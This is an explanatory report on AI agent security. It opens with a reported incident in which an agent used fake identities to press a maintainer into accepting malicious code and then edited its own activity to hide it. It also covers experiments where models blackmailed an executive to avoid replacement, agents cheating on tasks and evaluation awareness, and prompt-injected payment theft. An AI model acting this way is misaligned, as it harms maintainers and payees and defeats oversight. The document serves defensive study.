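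In the most serious sequence, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

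Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none. About one in five Mythos 5 runs went out of bounds, but that rate is hard to interpret because the runs influenced each other. One agent had left public messages on GitHub, the site that hosts the project, offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the actions to a single line of activity by one agent.

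AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It had not told the agents to avoid social engineering. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since agents sometimes did the same when they had everything they needed. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself judged the behaviour severe.

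The agent was still trying to solve the challenge, so its goal had not changed. But it had read its instructions as permission to use any means, and it formed new sub-goals that AISI never intended, such as winning a maintainer's trust. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) calls this an authority failure, in which an agent uses access it already has to go far beyond its task. In a containment failure, the agent defeats the controls around it, as OpenAI's models did in an incident the company described in August. The distinction matters for detection because breaking out of a sandbox violates a technical rule, and AISI's agents never tried to break out. AISI noticed the incident only because one agent sent data through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The fake accounts would have looked to GitHub like any others whose users had logged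 in correctly.

Researchers had already seen agents cause harm deliberately in artificial settings. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave sixteen models from several developers access to email at fictional companies. Some models blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced, and in one version of the scenario Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the models few other options, and had not seen such behaviour in real use.

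Later models behave better on some tests, but the results conflict. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes outside evaluations in which Astra attempted simulated attacks much like the one in AISI's incident, again with fake identities. A few days after releasing the model, OpenAI updated the card to say that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

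Good test results are also less reassuring if the model knows it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's findings on Mythos 5.2, which come from tools that read the model's internal states. In 43% of audit transcripts, the evidence linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by the model, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

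An agent may pursue the easier goal of appearing to have done its task instead of doing it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among models from November 2026, the rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. An accounts agent that cheated might mark an invoice as paid without paying it. Its log would contain a valid, authorised change to the invoice record, and the supplier would probably be the first to notice that the payment was missing.

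A goal can also drift during a long task. When the text outgrows what the model can process at once, the software has the model summarise it and continue from the summary, a step called compaction. From then on, the model may have only its own paraphrase of what Alice asked. If the summary turns "pay this week's approved invoices" into "pay this week's invoices", the agent will follow the broader instruction for the rest of the run. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) highlights a case in which OpenAI caught some of its models, during training, subverting themselves with instructions they wrote into their own summaries. A filter on outside mail would miss these instructions because the agent wrote them.

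Some incidents that people blame on rogue agents also have other causes. In 2026 a Meta employee used an AI agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum, and the agent posted an answer without permission. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent, ended up exposing user data*, which follows a report in The Information, an employee then acted on the flawed advice, and for more than two hours engineers had access to data they weren't authorised to see. Meta confirmed the incident and gave it its second-highest severity rating.

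The agent overstepped by posting the answer, but an employee then made the change that exposed the data. Some accounts wrongly suggest that the agent exposed it with its own credentials. The agent's bad advice may have been a failure of competence rather than a change of goal. An access log for the data would lead investigators to the employee, and they would need the forum post to find the agent's part.

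### Goal hijacking and privilege abuse in the OWASP list

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, lists goal hijacking and identity abuse separately in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) as malicious content altering an agent's objectives or decision path. Fidelis Security distinguishes this entry from the next two. In ASI01, an attacker changes what the agent is trying to do. In Tool Misuse and Exploitation (ASI02), the agent uses a permitted tool in an unintended way. In Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03), someone exploits credentials, delegated permissions or trust between agents to gain access the agent shouldn't have.

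By that account, the invoice theft is a goal hijack and a misuse of tools, but not privilege abuse, because the agent had permission for everything it used. Astrix's *The OWASP Agentic Top 10 just dropped* describes ASI03 more broadly, as attackers exploiting inherited credentials, delegated permissions or trust between agents. The thief exploited permissions that Alice had delegated, so by this description the theft fits all three entries.

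Other entries overlap too. Astrix lists prompt injection among the causes of tool misuse. Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06) is a separate entry, although a poisoned memory that redirects payments also changes the agent's goal. Rogue Agents (ASI10) covers both compromised and misaligned agents, so it includes hijacked agents as well as agents like AISI's, which nobody had attacked.

ASI01 and ASI03 are easier to distinguish if they describe faults rather than incidents, since one incident can involve several faults. Suppose the thief's email had also led the accounts agent to a forgotten administrator password, and the agent had used it to raise its own payment limit. The company would then have two faults to repair, and deleting the password would fix only the second. The agent would still obey the next such email. In the actual theft, the email changed the agent's goal, and the agent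 had no excess access to remove.

The number of incidents counted under each entry on the list depends on how one sorts incidents that fit more than one entry. Astrix, which sells identity security, says that the list "places identity at the center", because three of the top four risks concern identities, tools and delegated trust. One of those three is tool misuse, but Astrix itself names prompt injection as a cause of it, so many of the same incidents could equally count as goal hijacking.

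## Security models that combine identity, permission and goal

Lists like OWASP's sort attacks after they have happened, but a company also needs a test to apply to each action beforehand. The usual test checks identity and permission, and a company that relies on it treats any action that passes both as secure.

### Where the usual inference fails

Applied to the stolen 4,800 euros, the reasoning runs as follows:

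1. The payment request came from the accounts agent.
2. The company allows the accounts agent to make such payments.
3. An agent uses its permissions on behalf of the people who granted them.
4. A permitted payment made on those people's behalf is secure.
5. Therefore the payment was secure.

The certificate proved where the request came from, and the token proved that the company allows such payments. If "secure" means only that nobody has misused the company's authority, a permitted payment made on the company's behalf is secure almost by definition, even if it is a bad idea. But on the day of the theft, the agent was not using its permissions on behalf of the people who granted them, and neither the certificate nor the token was evidence that it was.

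With older software, engineers could usually take that claim for granted. Programmers fixed a payroll program's purpose when they wrote it, and the company could test the program before giving it access to anything. Exceptions such as Hardy's compiler came from faults that someone could find by studying the code. With an agent, the claim can be true when Alice makes her request and false three tool calls later. For the argument to hold, the company has to replace the general claim with a check, for every action, that the agent is pursuing an objective the company has authorised.

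### The eight combinations

Identity, permission and goal can each be in order or not, which gives eight combinations. In the table below, identity is in order if the party making the request is the one its credential names. Permission is in order if the company's rules allow the action for whatever identity the party presents. The goal is in order if the party is pursuing an authorised objective.

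| Identity | Permission | Goal | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The accounts agent pays an approved invoice |
| Yes | Yes | No | The thief's email gets the agent to pay the thief 4,800 euros |
| Yes | No | Yes | The agent tries to pay a genuine invoice for 12,000 euros, above its limit |
| Yes | No | No | The thief's email gets the agent to try to open the payroll file |
| No | Yes | Yes | The agent finds an administrator's old password and uses it to pay the 12,000-euro invoice |
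| No | Yes | No | A thief steals the agent's key and pays themselves 4,800 euros |
| No | No | Yes | A colleague's script borrows the agent's key to try to pay the 12,000-euro invoice |
| No | No | No | A thief with the stolen key tries to open the payroll file |

Perfect checks on identity and permission would stop the last six cases but allow the first two, which differ from each other only in the goal.

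Three of the six cases that the checks stop are attempts to pay a genuine debt. Stopping these payments is still right, because the company presumably set the limit so that a person would review larger ones. An intact goal therefore can't replace permissions. NIST made a similar point when it warned that a tightly limited agent may look for forgotten credentials. An agent can do that while carrying out its proper job.

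The table shows only that every combination is possible. In practice the properties tend to fail together, because people who steal keys rarely intend to use them for the company's goals. The result also depends on a narrow definition of "permission". If authorisation includes the purpose of an action, as in Okta's slogan, the invoice theft was never authorised and belongs in the fourth row.

### One test for each action

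Siu and colleagues, whose notation for an agent's choice of action appeared earlier, combine the three properties in a single test. They published it in March 2026. It begins with the execution context, which is everything that matters in deciding whether the agent's action at step $t$ is legitimate:

$$C_t = (p, \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}, M_t, E_t, S_{\mathrm{auth},t}, G)$$

The request $p$, the trajectory $\mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}$ and the memory $M_t$ are defined as before. $E_t$ is the state of outside systems, such as the supplier records. A source is anything that supplies the agent with information, including people, tools, files, websites and the agent itself. $S_{\mathrm{auth},t}$ is the set of sources authenticated at step $t$, so Alice leaves the set when she logs out.

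The permission graph $G$ consists of all the sources and a set $R$ of pairs, where $(s, s')$ is in $R$ if source $s$ may access or influence source $s'$. An ordinary access table would record that the accounts agent may edit supplier records, and the graph can also record whether the sender of an email may influence those records.

Authentication serves a different purpose here than it did with certificates. Siu and colleagues assume that the agent can already prove its identity to the payment system. Their test checks who supplied the instructions the agent is following.

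A system needs five functions to apply the test. Siu and colleagues call them oracles because they always return the right answer, however hard it might be to compute.

| Oracle | What it returns | Example from the payment run |
|---|---|---|
| $H_p(p)$ | The objective $o_0$ contained in the user's request | Pay this week's approved invoices |
| $H_{Tr}(\mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}, o_0)$ | 1 if the steps so far serve that objective, 0 if not | 1 while the agent compares invoices with supplier records |
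| $H_a(a_t, \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}, o_0)$ | 1 if the next action serves that objective, 0 if not | 0 if the agent is about to open the payroll file |
| $I(a_t, f, M_t, p, \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1})$ | The inputs that acted as instructions for the action | Alice's request, the thief's email or both |
| $\mathcal{L}(x)$ | The sources of an input $x$ | Alice or the thief |

Four properties are defined in terms of these oracles. Siu and colleagues illustrate them with a cooking assistant that finds recipes and orders ingredients.

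Task alignment requires that the agent is allowed to pursue the user's objective and that its steps so far serve that objective. Suppose the user asks for ingredients, and the assistant also puts a new frying pan in the basket because the recipe recommends a particular brand. Task alignment fails because the assistant has widened the job from buying food to buying equipment without being told to.

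Action alignment applies to each action separately. An assistant asked to suggest recipes might switch on the microphone and listen to the household's conversation for hints about ingredients. It is still working on recipes, but the request for recipes doesn't authorise recording.

Source authorisation requires instructions to come from authenticated sources. In one example, a recipe page contains the words "use payment method ending in 9876" and the assistant pays with that card. Paying for the food is part of the assistant's job, but the website was not authorised to choose the card.

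Data isolation requires information to flow only where the graph permits. It fails if the assistant learns one user's grocery budget and later mentions it to another user.

An action is secure when all four properties hold. In slightly simplified notation, with $\wedge$ for "and", $\vee$ for "or" and $\forall$ for "for every":

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{secure}(a_t, C_t) \iff\ & o_0 \in O \ \wedge\ H_{Tr}(\mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}, o_0) = 1 && \text{(task alignment)} \\
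\wedge\ & H_a(a_t, \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}, o_0) = 1 && \text{(action alignment)} \\
\wedge\ & \forall x \in X,\ \forall s \in \mathcal{L}(x):\ s \in S_{\mathrm{auth},t} \ \vee\ H_a(a_t, \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}, o_0) = 1 && \text{(source authorisation)} \\
\wedge\ & \forall s \in \mathcal{L}(y),\ \forall s' \in D:\ (s, s') \in R && \text{(data isolation)}
\end{aligned}
$$

$O$ is the set of objectives the agent may pursue, and $X$ is the set of inputs that $I$ returns. The tool call contains the information $y$ and sends it to every destination in the set $D$.

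### The invoice theft, step by step

Alice's request gives the objective $o_0$, which is to pay this week's approved invoices. When the agent opens the mailbox, all four properties hold, because it is following Alice's instruction and needs the mail to find the invoices. The thief's email is now in the trajectory, but Siu and colleagues count an instruction in outside data as an attack only if the agent acts on it, so there is no violation yet.

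Next, the agent edits the supplier's record. Task alignment still holds, because $H_{Tr}$ evaluates only the steps before the current action, and in those steps the agent only read mail. This oracle can therefore detect a change of goal only after the agent has taken a step towards the new one.

Action alignment is harder to judge, because updating the record could be part of the job. Suppliers do change banks, and a payment to a closed account wouldn't serve Alice's objective. $H_a$ depends only on the action, the trajectory and the objective. If the real supplier had sent exactly the same email, all three would be the same, so $H_a$ would be too.

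The two cases differ in who sent the email, which $\mathcal{L}$ returns. Source authorisation treats the thief and the supplier alike because neither has logged in to the company's systems. Data isolation can separate them if the company's graph lets each supplier, and no other outsider, influence that supplier's record. The new account number came from the thief, who has no permission to influence the record, so the edit fails the test. A permission check therefore stops the theft at this step, and applying it depends on the identity of someone outside the company. Even a perfect judgement of whether the edit serves Alice's purpose would not be enough, given the information available to $H_a$.

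The payment of 4,800 euros is easier to judge. Unless this week's approved invoices include one for that amount from that supplier, the payment doesn't serve Alice's objective, so action alignment fails.

If the theft succeeds, the false account number will still be in the record the following Friday, when the agent pays a genuine, approved invoice from the same supplier. The agent is following only Alice's instruction, and its tool call specifies the supplier and the invoice amount, both from sources permitted to supply them. The money goes to the thief even though all four properties hold.

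The test misses this payment because the false account number is now part of $E_t$, the state of the outside systems. $E_t$ belongs to the execution context, but none of the five oracles takes it as an input. Siu and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in the framework, which doesn't model how changes from separate actions build up. For example, an agent might copy a sensitive file into a shared folder and later open the whole folder to everyone. Each action could serve its task, but together they expose the file.

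### A condition that does no work

Another fault in the formula is that its third line is redundant. An action satisfies that line if every instruction behind it came from an authenticated source, or if $H_a = 1$. The second line already requires $H_a = 1$, so deleting the third would never change the result.

This conflicts with Siu and colleagues' claim that all four properties are necessary, and with their payment card example. They state that both alignment checks pass in that example, but that the website's choice of card still violates source authorisation. The third line of the formula would accept that choice.

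Removing the exception would cause a different problem. If a user tells the assistant to follow a recipe from a website, the instruction to bake at 350°F comes from an unauthenticated source, but the assistant should follow it. A better condition would record which decisions the user has left to outside text, so a recipe could set the oven temperature but not choose the card. Qu and colleagues allow limited delegation of this kind. For the accounts agent, an approved invoice could set the amount of a payment but not the account that receives it.

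### Serving the wrong goal well

In a position paper four months later, *Position*, much the same group (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) changed two of the definitions. They dropped the exception, so an agent may act only on commands from sources that its deployer has authorised to give them. They also judged action alignment against the objective the agent is currently pursuing, whereas the March framework used the objective in the user's original request.

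As a result, an action can pass the check even when the goal behind it is unauthorised. In one of the position paper's examples, an agent deletes a file, either because the file's owner asked it to or because an untrusted document contained the instruction. An agent that follows the document's instruction has taken on the goal of deleting the file, and the deletion serves that goal, so action alignment holds in both cases. Source authorisation and task alignment fail in the second case, and Siu and colleagues write that the pass on action alignment then "carries no security weight".

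The same thing happens with the accounts agent. Once its goal has changed to paying a supplier at a new account, changing the record and sending the money both serve that goal. A monitor that inferred the agent's goal from its recent behaviour and checked each action against it would approve the theft.

The July definition helps identify what went wrong. Suppose a coding agent has to free up storage space and deletes the production database. If it was still trying to free up space, action alignment failed, because it chose a terrible means to an authorised end. If it had abandoned that job and set out to destroy data, task alignment failed. The command is the same in both cases, but whoever repairs the agent needs to know which failure occurred.

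Siu and colleagues don't apply their rule consistently in the position paper. In another example, a help-desk agent is investigating why a user, Bob, can't log in. A false entry in the support logs describes Bob as a verified administrator, and the agent changes its plan to giving him administrator access, then does so. Siu and colleagues count this as a failure of action alignment because giving Bob access doesn't serve the investigation. By their July definition, the action should pass, since it served the agent's current objective.

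The March definition is safer for deciding whether to block an action, because comparing each action with Alice's request can catch both a bad step and a changed goal. The monitor also doesn't have to infer what the agent is now trying to do first.

### Forty-five injection tasks

The position paper mainly argues that the security of an agent's action depends on its context, and that researchers have been judging the action alone. The evidence comes from AgentDojo and WASP, two benchmarks that plant instructions in the material an agent reads and measure whether the agent carries them out. One author reviewed 45 of these injected tasks, 27 from AgentDojo and 18 from WASP, and for each found an ordinary situation in which a user might ask for the same thing.

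One task changes the recipient of a recurring payment, which is close to what happened at Alice's company. A tenant might ask for the same change when a new firm takes over management of the building. A WASP task adds an outsider to a software project as an owner, as a start-up might do for a new co-founder. Another deletes the user's project, which the user might want if it was a failed experiment.

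A single counterexample refutes the claim that an action is always an attack, so the exercise supports the narrow conclusion that a filter which sees only the requested action can't be right in every case. One person can establish that if the scenarios are believable. But one person also judged whether they were believable, and the paper reports no standard or second opinion for that judgement. Most of the scenarios are easy to accept, but a few are strained. One task sends 30,000 dollars in instalments of less than 10,000 dollars each, which the author explains as a house buyer staying within daily transfer limits. Many banks would want to look at those transfers even if the customer had ordered them.

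The exercise also doesn't show how common the innocent versions are. If 99 out of 100 instructions to forward a security code to an outsider came from attackers, a filter that blocked all 100 would be wrong once and still be worth having. Measuring how useful such filters are would require a sample of real requests, whereas the author deliberately looked for innocent explanations.

In some of the scenarios, whether an instruction is safe to follow depends on more than who gave it. The order to send as much money as possible to a particular account is innocent because the account belongs to the user. If a fraudster had talked the user into giving the same order over the phone, it would still come from an authenticated source, but the money would go to a thief.

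The position paper is more convincing on what benchmarks should count as a failure. Refusing everything that looks harmful makes an agent less useful and no better at recognising whose orders to follow. In WASP, some agents appeared safe only because they weren't capable enough to complete the attacker's task. Siu and colleagues argue that an agent's security fails when it accepts an unauthorised task, whether or not it finishes the task. By that standard, an accounts agent that tries to pay the thief fails just as badly if a mistyped account number stops the payment.

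### What the framework assumes

The oracles specify what a defence would need to know. Siu and colleagues compare them to ideal functionalities in cryptography, which describe what a perfectly trustworthy party would do, as a standard for real protocols. They don't claim that anyone can build the oracles, and practical systems only approximate them.

Instruction attribution, the job of $I$, may remain difficult even with better engineering. Siu and colleagues define an instruction as an input that caused an action. They acknowledge that nearly everything a model reads has some influence on what it does next, but $I$ has to class each input as an instruction or not. In an honest payment run, Alice's request and the supplier's invoice both cause the payment. If the invoice counts as an instruction, a strict rule on sources blocks every payment. If it doesn't, someone has to explain why a thief's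 email with a false invoice attached should count.

The framework excludes attackers who tamper with a model's training or an agent's code. $I$ can return only inputs, so it can't attribute an action to the model's weights. In the earlier case of a model trained to favour one supplier, it would return Alice's request, and source authorisation would hold. The alignment checks could still catch the agent paying next week's invoice early, because Alice asked only for this week's. They would not flag the agent for paying the favoured supplier first every Friday.

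The set $O$ of permitted objectives is also vulnerable to tampering. Siu and colleagues describe $O$ as an ideal, but add that a model's safety training typically sets the boundary of $O$. Someone who corrupted that training could change both the agent's behaviour and the standard for judging it. A company could avoid this by defining the permitted objectives itself, outside the model. This is closer to the approach Copty and colleagues take in Intent Preservation.

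Siu and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and found that every attack documented in them violates at least one of the four properties. This is some evidence that the properties cover the known attacks, but the properties are broad, and Siu and colleagues designed them to organise those attacks. They don't claim the list is complete. They also leave out attacks that only stop an agent from working, such as an email that keeps the accounts agent busy until the invoices are overdue.

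The framework also covers only one agent acting for one user. If the accounts agent hands its payments to a separate payment agent, the framework has no rule for how Alice's objective passes to the second agent or which properties the handover must satisfy.

### NIST's agent identity project

In the position paper, Siu and colleagues accept that authorisation and least privilege are the right ideas, but blame the way developers have applied them to agents. NIST is working on how to apply them better, starting with identity. On 5 February 2026, Booth and colleagues proposed a project to show how organisations could use existing identity standards for AI agents. In their draft, they ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, how agents differ from other software, what metadata an agent's identity needs, and how standards might have to change to deal with new risks.

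NIST invited comments on the draft until 2 April. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme note for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a November talk by Galluzzo (2026), who co-wrote the draft.

According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the project's first phase does not cover external agents from untrusted sources, although later phases might. If a supplier used its own agent to send invoices to Alice's company, this phase would cover only the agent at Alice's end. The standards under consideration include OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE, MCP, a standard for managing accounts across systems and another for access policies, but none of these covers the agent's goal.

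NIST's August post, which warned about shared passwords and careless approvals, was the first in a series based partly on those comments. It treats an agent's goal mainly as a reason to limit the agent's access. Agents with broad instructions may try several routes to an objective and use tools or data that nobody expected, so an agent with too much access could delete an entire dataset. NIST recommends linking an agent's identity to a person, narrowing the rights that person delegates, and running local agents in a sandbox that limits what they can touch. It says the first two measures help keep an agent's actions in line with what people and organisations expect, but Alice's agent already had its own identity and limited permissions when it paid the thief.

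The post also discusses elicitation, a feature of MCP that lets an agent ask the user for more information during a task. This can help protect the goal, since an agent that is unsure about a supplier's new account could ask Alice. But NIST warns that an agent could use the feature to ask for her password and then impersonate her, which would undermine the agent's separate identity. The MCP specification warns against using elicitation for sensitive information.

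*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) appeared on 27 October in NIST's series on agentic identity, authentication and authorisation. NIST had announced that the post would set out principles of identity and authorisation for durable agent design. An online resource hub and further publications are due to follow.

The August post comes closest to a check on goals when it briefly mentions approved "flight plans" for an agent's actions, which some model developers are working on. NIST presents these plans as a way to reduce the number of approvals people have to give, but the company could also judge the agent's actions against them. If Alice had approved a plan that included payments but no changes to supplier records, the agent's first wrong step would have departed from the plan.

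## Binding a stated purpose to a credential

A company could go further than approving a plan and attach the approved purpose to the permission itself. The payment system would then check what a payment is for as well as who requests it, and could refuse an otherwise permitted payment that didn't fit the approved purpose. Some databases already work similarly, labelling data with the purposes for which people may use it.

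Checking a tool call against the user's stated purpose is meant to catch what Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, call "intent-tool mismatch". This occurs when the agent's credentials permit a tool call that nothing in the user's current request justifies. For example, an agent may have permission to read records and to export them, because different jobs need each. If a user asks for a summary and the agent exports all the records, a check on credentials alone won't detect the mismatch.

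### Who writes the purpose and who checks it

Several designs from 2025 and 2026 try to add the missing check. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) puts the purpose in a delegation token, and *Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) puts it in a modified access token. Conseca (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) generates a new policy for each task. Zhu and Wang use short-lived "intent certificates". Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft standard developed with Google, uses a chain of signed payment credentials.

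| Design | Who writes the purpose | Who signs or issues it | What the check compares | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation token | The user, with a model's help | The user | The agent's access with a list of resources | The service |
| Agentic JWT | The developer, in advance | The authorisation server | The agent's current step with a registered workflow | The authorisation server, then the API |
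| Conseca | A model, for each task | Nobody | Each tool call with the task's policy | Software around the agent |
| Intent certificate | Rules or a model, from the user's message | A gateway | The tool, its arguments and its likely effect with the request | The gateway |
| Verifiable Intent | The user, often from an agent's draft | The user's device | The payee, merchant and amount with the user's limits | The payment network and the merchant |

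South and colleagues suggest that the delegation token can include a summary of the agent's goal, mainly so that a service can guide the agent to the right part of its site. They consider plain language too ambiguous to enforce by itself, so they have a model translate the user's words into a formal policy that lists resources, such as the folders an agent may open.

In Agentic JWT, the purpose is a step in a registered workflow. The developer registers each agent's prompt template, tools and settings with the authorisation server, along with the order of steps each job may follow. A small library inside the agent's process tracks the current step and requests a token for it when the agent needs to call an API. The server checks the agent's configuration against the registered hash, confirms that the workflow allows the step, and signs a token that identifies the configuration and the step.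 The API then verifies the token and a signature made with the agent's key.

Suppose Alice's company registers the payment run as "read mail, match invoices, pay". The workflow has no step for editing a supplier's record, so the server would refuse a token for the thief's edit. But if the company registers a step for suppliers that change banks, the thief's edit will get a valid token too. The token describes a kind of job the developer had in mind and need not include Alice's request.

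Registration is also a burden, because the developer has to repeat it whenever a prompt, tool or workflow changes. The hash covers the prompt template but not the text the software inserts into it at run time, which sometimes comes from other tools. Goswami acknowledges that legitimate insertions are hard to distinguish from injections. He reports that a prototype with four software-patching agents blocked every threat he tried, but leaves the full results to a later paper. The protocol, described in *Agentic JWT Protocol* (June 2026), is still a draft at the IETF, the internet standards body.

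Conseca writes rules for each task, so it needs no registered workflows. Before the agent starts work, a model generates the rules from the user's request and any context the developer trusts. The rules state which tools the agent may call and with what arguments, and ordinary code enforces them. The agent would therefore get different rules for paying invoices and for updating supplier details. The model isn't given the body of a stranger's email, so the thief can't use it to get looser rules, but the rules also can't take account of anything an honest supplier has written.

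Intent certificates also start from the request. The gateway accepts only the user's authenticated message as a source of authority, and ignores attachments, web pages and the agent's memory. It first removes any tools the request doesn't need from the list the model sees. It then checks each call the model proposes:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{Consistent}(C, t, x, \hat{e}) \iff\ & \mathrm{Class}(t) \subseteq I^+ \ \wedge\ \mathrm{Class}(t) \cap I^- = \emptyset \\
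\wedge\ & B_R(x) = 1 \ \wedge\ B_E(\hat{e}) = 1
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $C$ is the certificate, $t$ is the tool, $x$ is the set of arguments and $\hat{e}$ is a cautious estimate of what the call will do. The tool's class, such as "read" or "delete", must be among the allowed classes $I^+$ and not among the denied classes $I^-$. $B_R$ and $B_E$ equal 1 when the resources and the effect, respectively, stay within the certificate's limits. If a user asks for an entry of 23.50 and the agent tries to create one of 2,350, the tool's class is allowed but the amount is outside the certificate's limits.

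A risky call that passes may still go to a person for review. A request with several parts gets several certificates. If a user asks an agent to find duplicate records and delete the one they choose, the first certificate covers only the search, and the gateway issues the second after the user has chosen.

Zhu and Wang prove that a certificate cannot add to an agent's permissions, because every call must also pass the ordinary permission check. Keeping the agent within the user's request is harder, because the certificate must be no broader than the request and the gateway must not underestimate what a call will do.

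### Signed limits on payments

Verifiable Intent has up to three layers of signatures. A card issuer or similar provider signs a credential that links the customer to a key on their device. If the customer is present for the final purchase, they sign it with that key. Otherwise, they use the key to sign a set of limits within which a named agent may shop, valid for between a day and a month. The agent then signs the final payment for the card network and the final basket for the merchant. A matching hash links the two, so nobody can attach the payment to a different basket.

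The standard is designed to fit Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which calls these signed statements mandates. A *Payment Mandate* can limit the payees, the amount of each payment, the total budget, the dates and the number of uses, while a *Checkout Mandate* can limit the merchants and items. According to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*, the two companies have given the standard and AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, whose working group will develop them further.

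Mastercard's announcement of the standard, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026), presents it as a way to tell whether an agent is doing exactly what its user asked "and nothing more", but the specification offers less than that. Software can check the amount, the payee and the merchant, but Mastercard describes the product's name, brand, colour and size as context only. In one of Mastercard's examples, a customer asks for "a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse". The signatures can establish the shop and the price limit, but not whether the racket is suitable.

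### The invoice theft under two signed purposes

Suppose the company owes the supplier 4,800 euros this week, and the thief knows it. Alice signs a token with the purpose "pay this week's approved invoices". The agent reads the thief's email, changes the supplier's bank details and requests the payment.

After verifying Alice's signature, the payment system has to decide whether the payment fits her stated purpose. The invoice is approved and the supplier and amount are correct, but her statement doesn't mention an account. Whether the earlier edit fits her purpose is also open to interpretation. The signature proves that Alice wanted the approved invoices paid, which was never in doubt. Whether the fraud succeeds depends on how someone interprets her statement.

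Now suppose Alice signs a list instead, which software compiled from the supplier records before the agent opened the mailbox.

| Field | Alice's signed list | The agent's request |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice | 2217 | 2217 |
| Supplier | The paper supplier | The paper supplier |
| Amount | 4,800 euros | 4,800 euros |
| Account number | Ends in 3107 | Ends in 8846 |

The payment system compares the fields, finds that the account numbers differ and refuses the payment. It doesn't have to interpret anything, and the agent can't alter the list without Alice's key, which it doesn't have. The check would work even if the email had taken complete control of the agent.

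However, the list has to contain the right fields. An AP2 payment mandate specifies a payee by an identifier, a name and optionally a website, but not an account number. That is reasonable for a card payment to a shop, because the card network already has a record of where to send the shop's money. But if Alice's company used the same format and looked up each account in its own supplier records, the money would still go to the thief even though the mandate named the right supplier.

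The numbers on the list must also come from a source the thief hasn't compromised. If the thief's edit had gone through a week earlier, the software would have copied the false account number and Alice would have signed it. The payment system must also record which entries it has paid, or a hijacked agent could pay the same invoice twice. AP2 similarly notes that enforcing a budget requires a running total of earlier payments.

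A signature can therefore protect a purpose only as far as someone can write that purpose as limits that software can check. These limits make the agent less flexible. A fixed list blocks payments to suppliers that really have changed banks, and it stops the agent from paying invoices that arrive after Alice signs. An ordinary payment program could do most of the work that remains. The agent could prepare the list, but then Alice would have to check it.

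A company can leave an agent some flexibility by fixing only the fields a thief most needs to change. Alice could sign the account numbers of all existing suppliers, a limit on each payment and a weekly total. The agent could then pay late invoices and take discounts for early payment, but it couldn't send money to a new account. It could still overpay a genuine supplier, but that loss would be smaller and easier to recover.

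### Tests of intent certificates

Zhu and Wang tested their certificates on OpenPort, an access gateway they helped design. OpenPort already checks permissions, and it can hold changes as drafts until a person reviews them.

One test used 176 artificial tasks, of which 102 were harmless and 74 were attacks or ambiguous requests. A fixed script, not a language model, chose the tool calls, and in the main condition Zhu and Wang wrote the certificates themselves. In all 74 attack or ambiguous cases, OpenPort alone either exposed a dangerous tool that the request didn't need or accepted an action that didn't fit the request. Neither failure occurred when certificates were added. With or without certificates, 43% of the harmless tasks were completed without review.

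The test confirms that the gateway correctly enforces a correct certificate. It is weak evidence that certificates prevent damage, because OpenPort alone had also let no harmful action take effect. Zhu and Wang wrote the tasks, the certificates and the standard for judging them, and acknowledge that this makes the test partly circular.

In the harder live runs, three models with downloadable weights (GPT-OSS-120B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-Next-80B) wrote the certificates and chose the tool calls. Each attempted 34 artificial tasks three times, for 306 trials in all. In the 198 trials with attacks or ambiguous requests, no harmful action took effect, but the gateway accepted 40 drafts that didn't fit the user's request. In the 108 harmless trials, the agents completed no tasks. They produced an acceptable draft for review in 36, and most of the others failed because the model wrote a malformed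 tool call.

The agents took no harmful actions, but this is much less impressive because they did nothing useful either. Zhu and Wang also didn't run the same models on OpenPort without certificates, so their results don't show how much the certificates contributed. Newer models would probably write fewer malformed calls, which could increase both useful and harmful actions.

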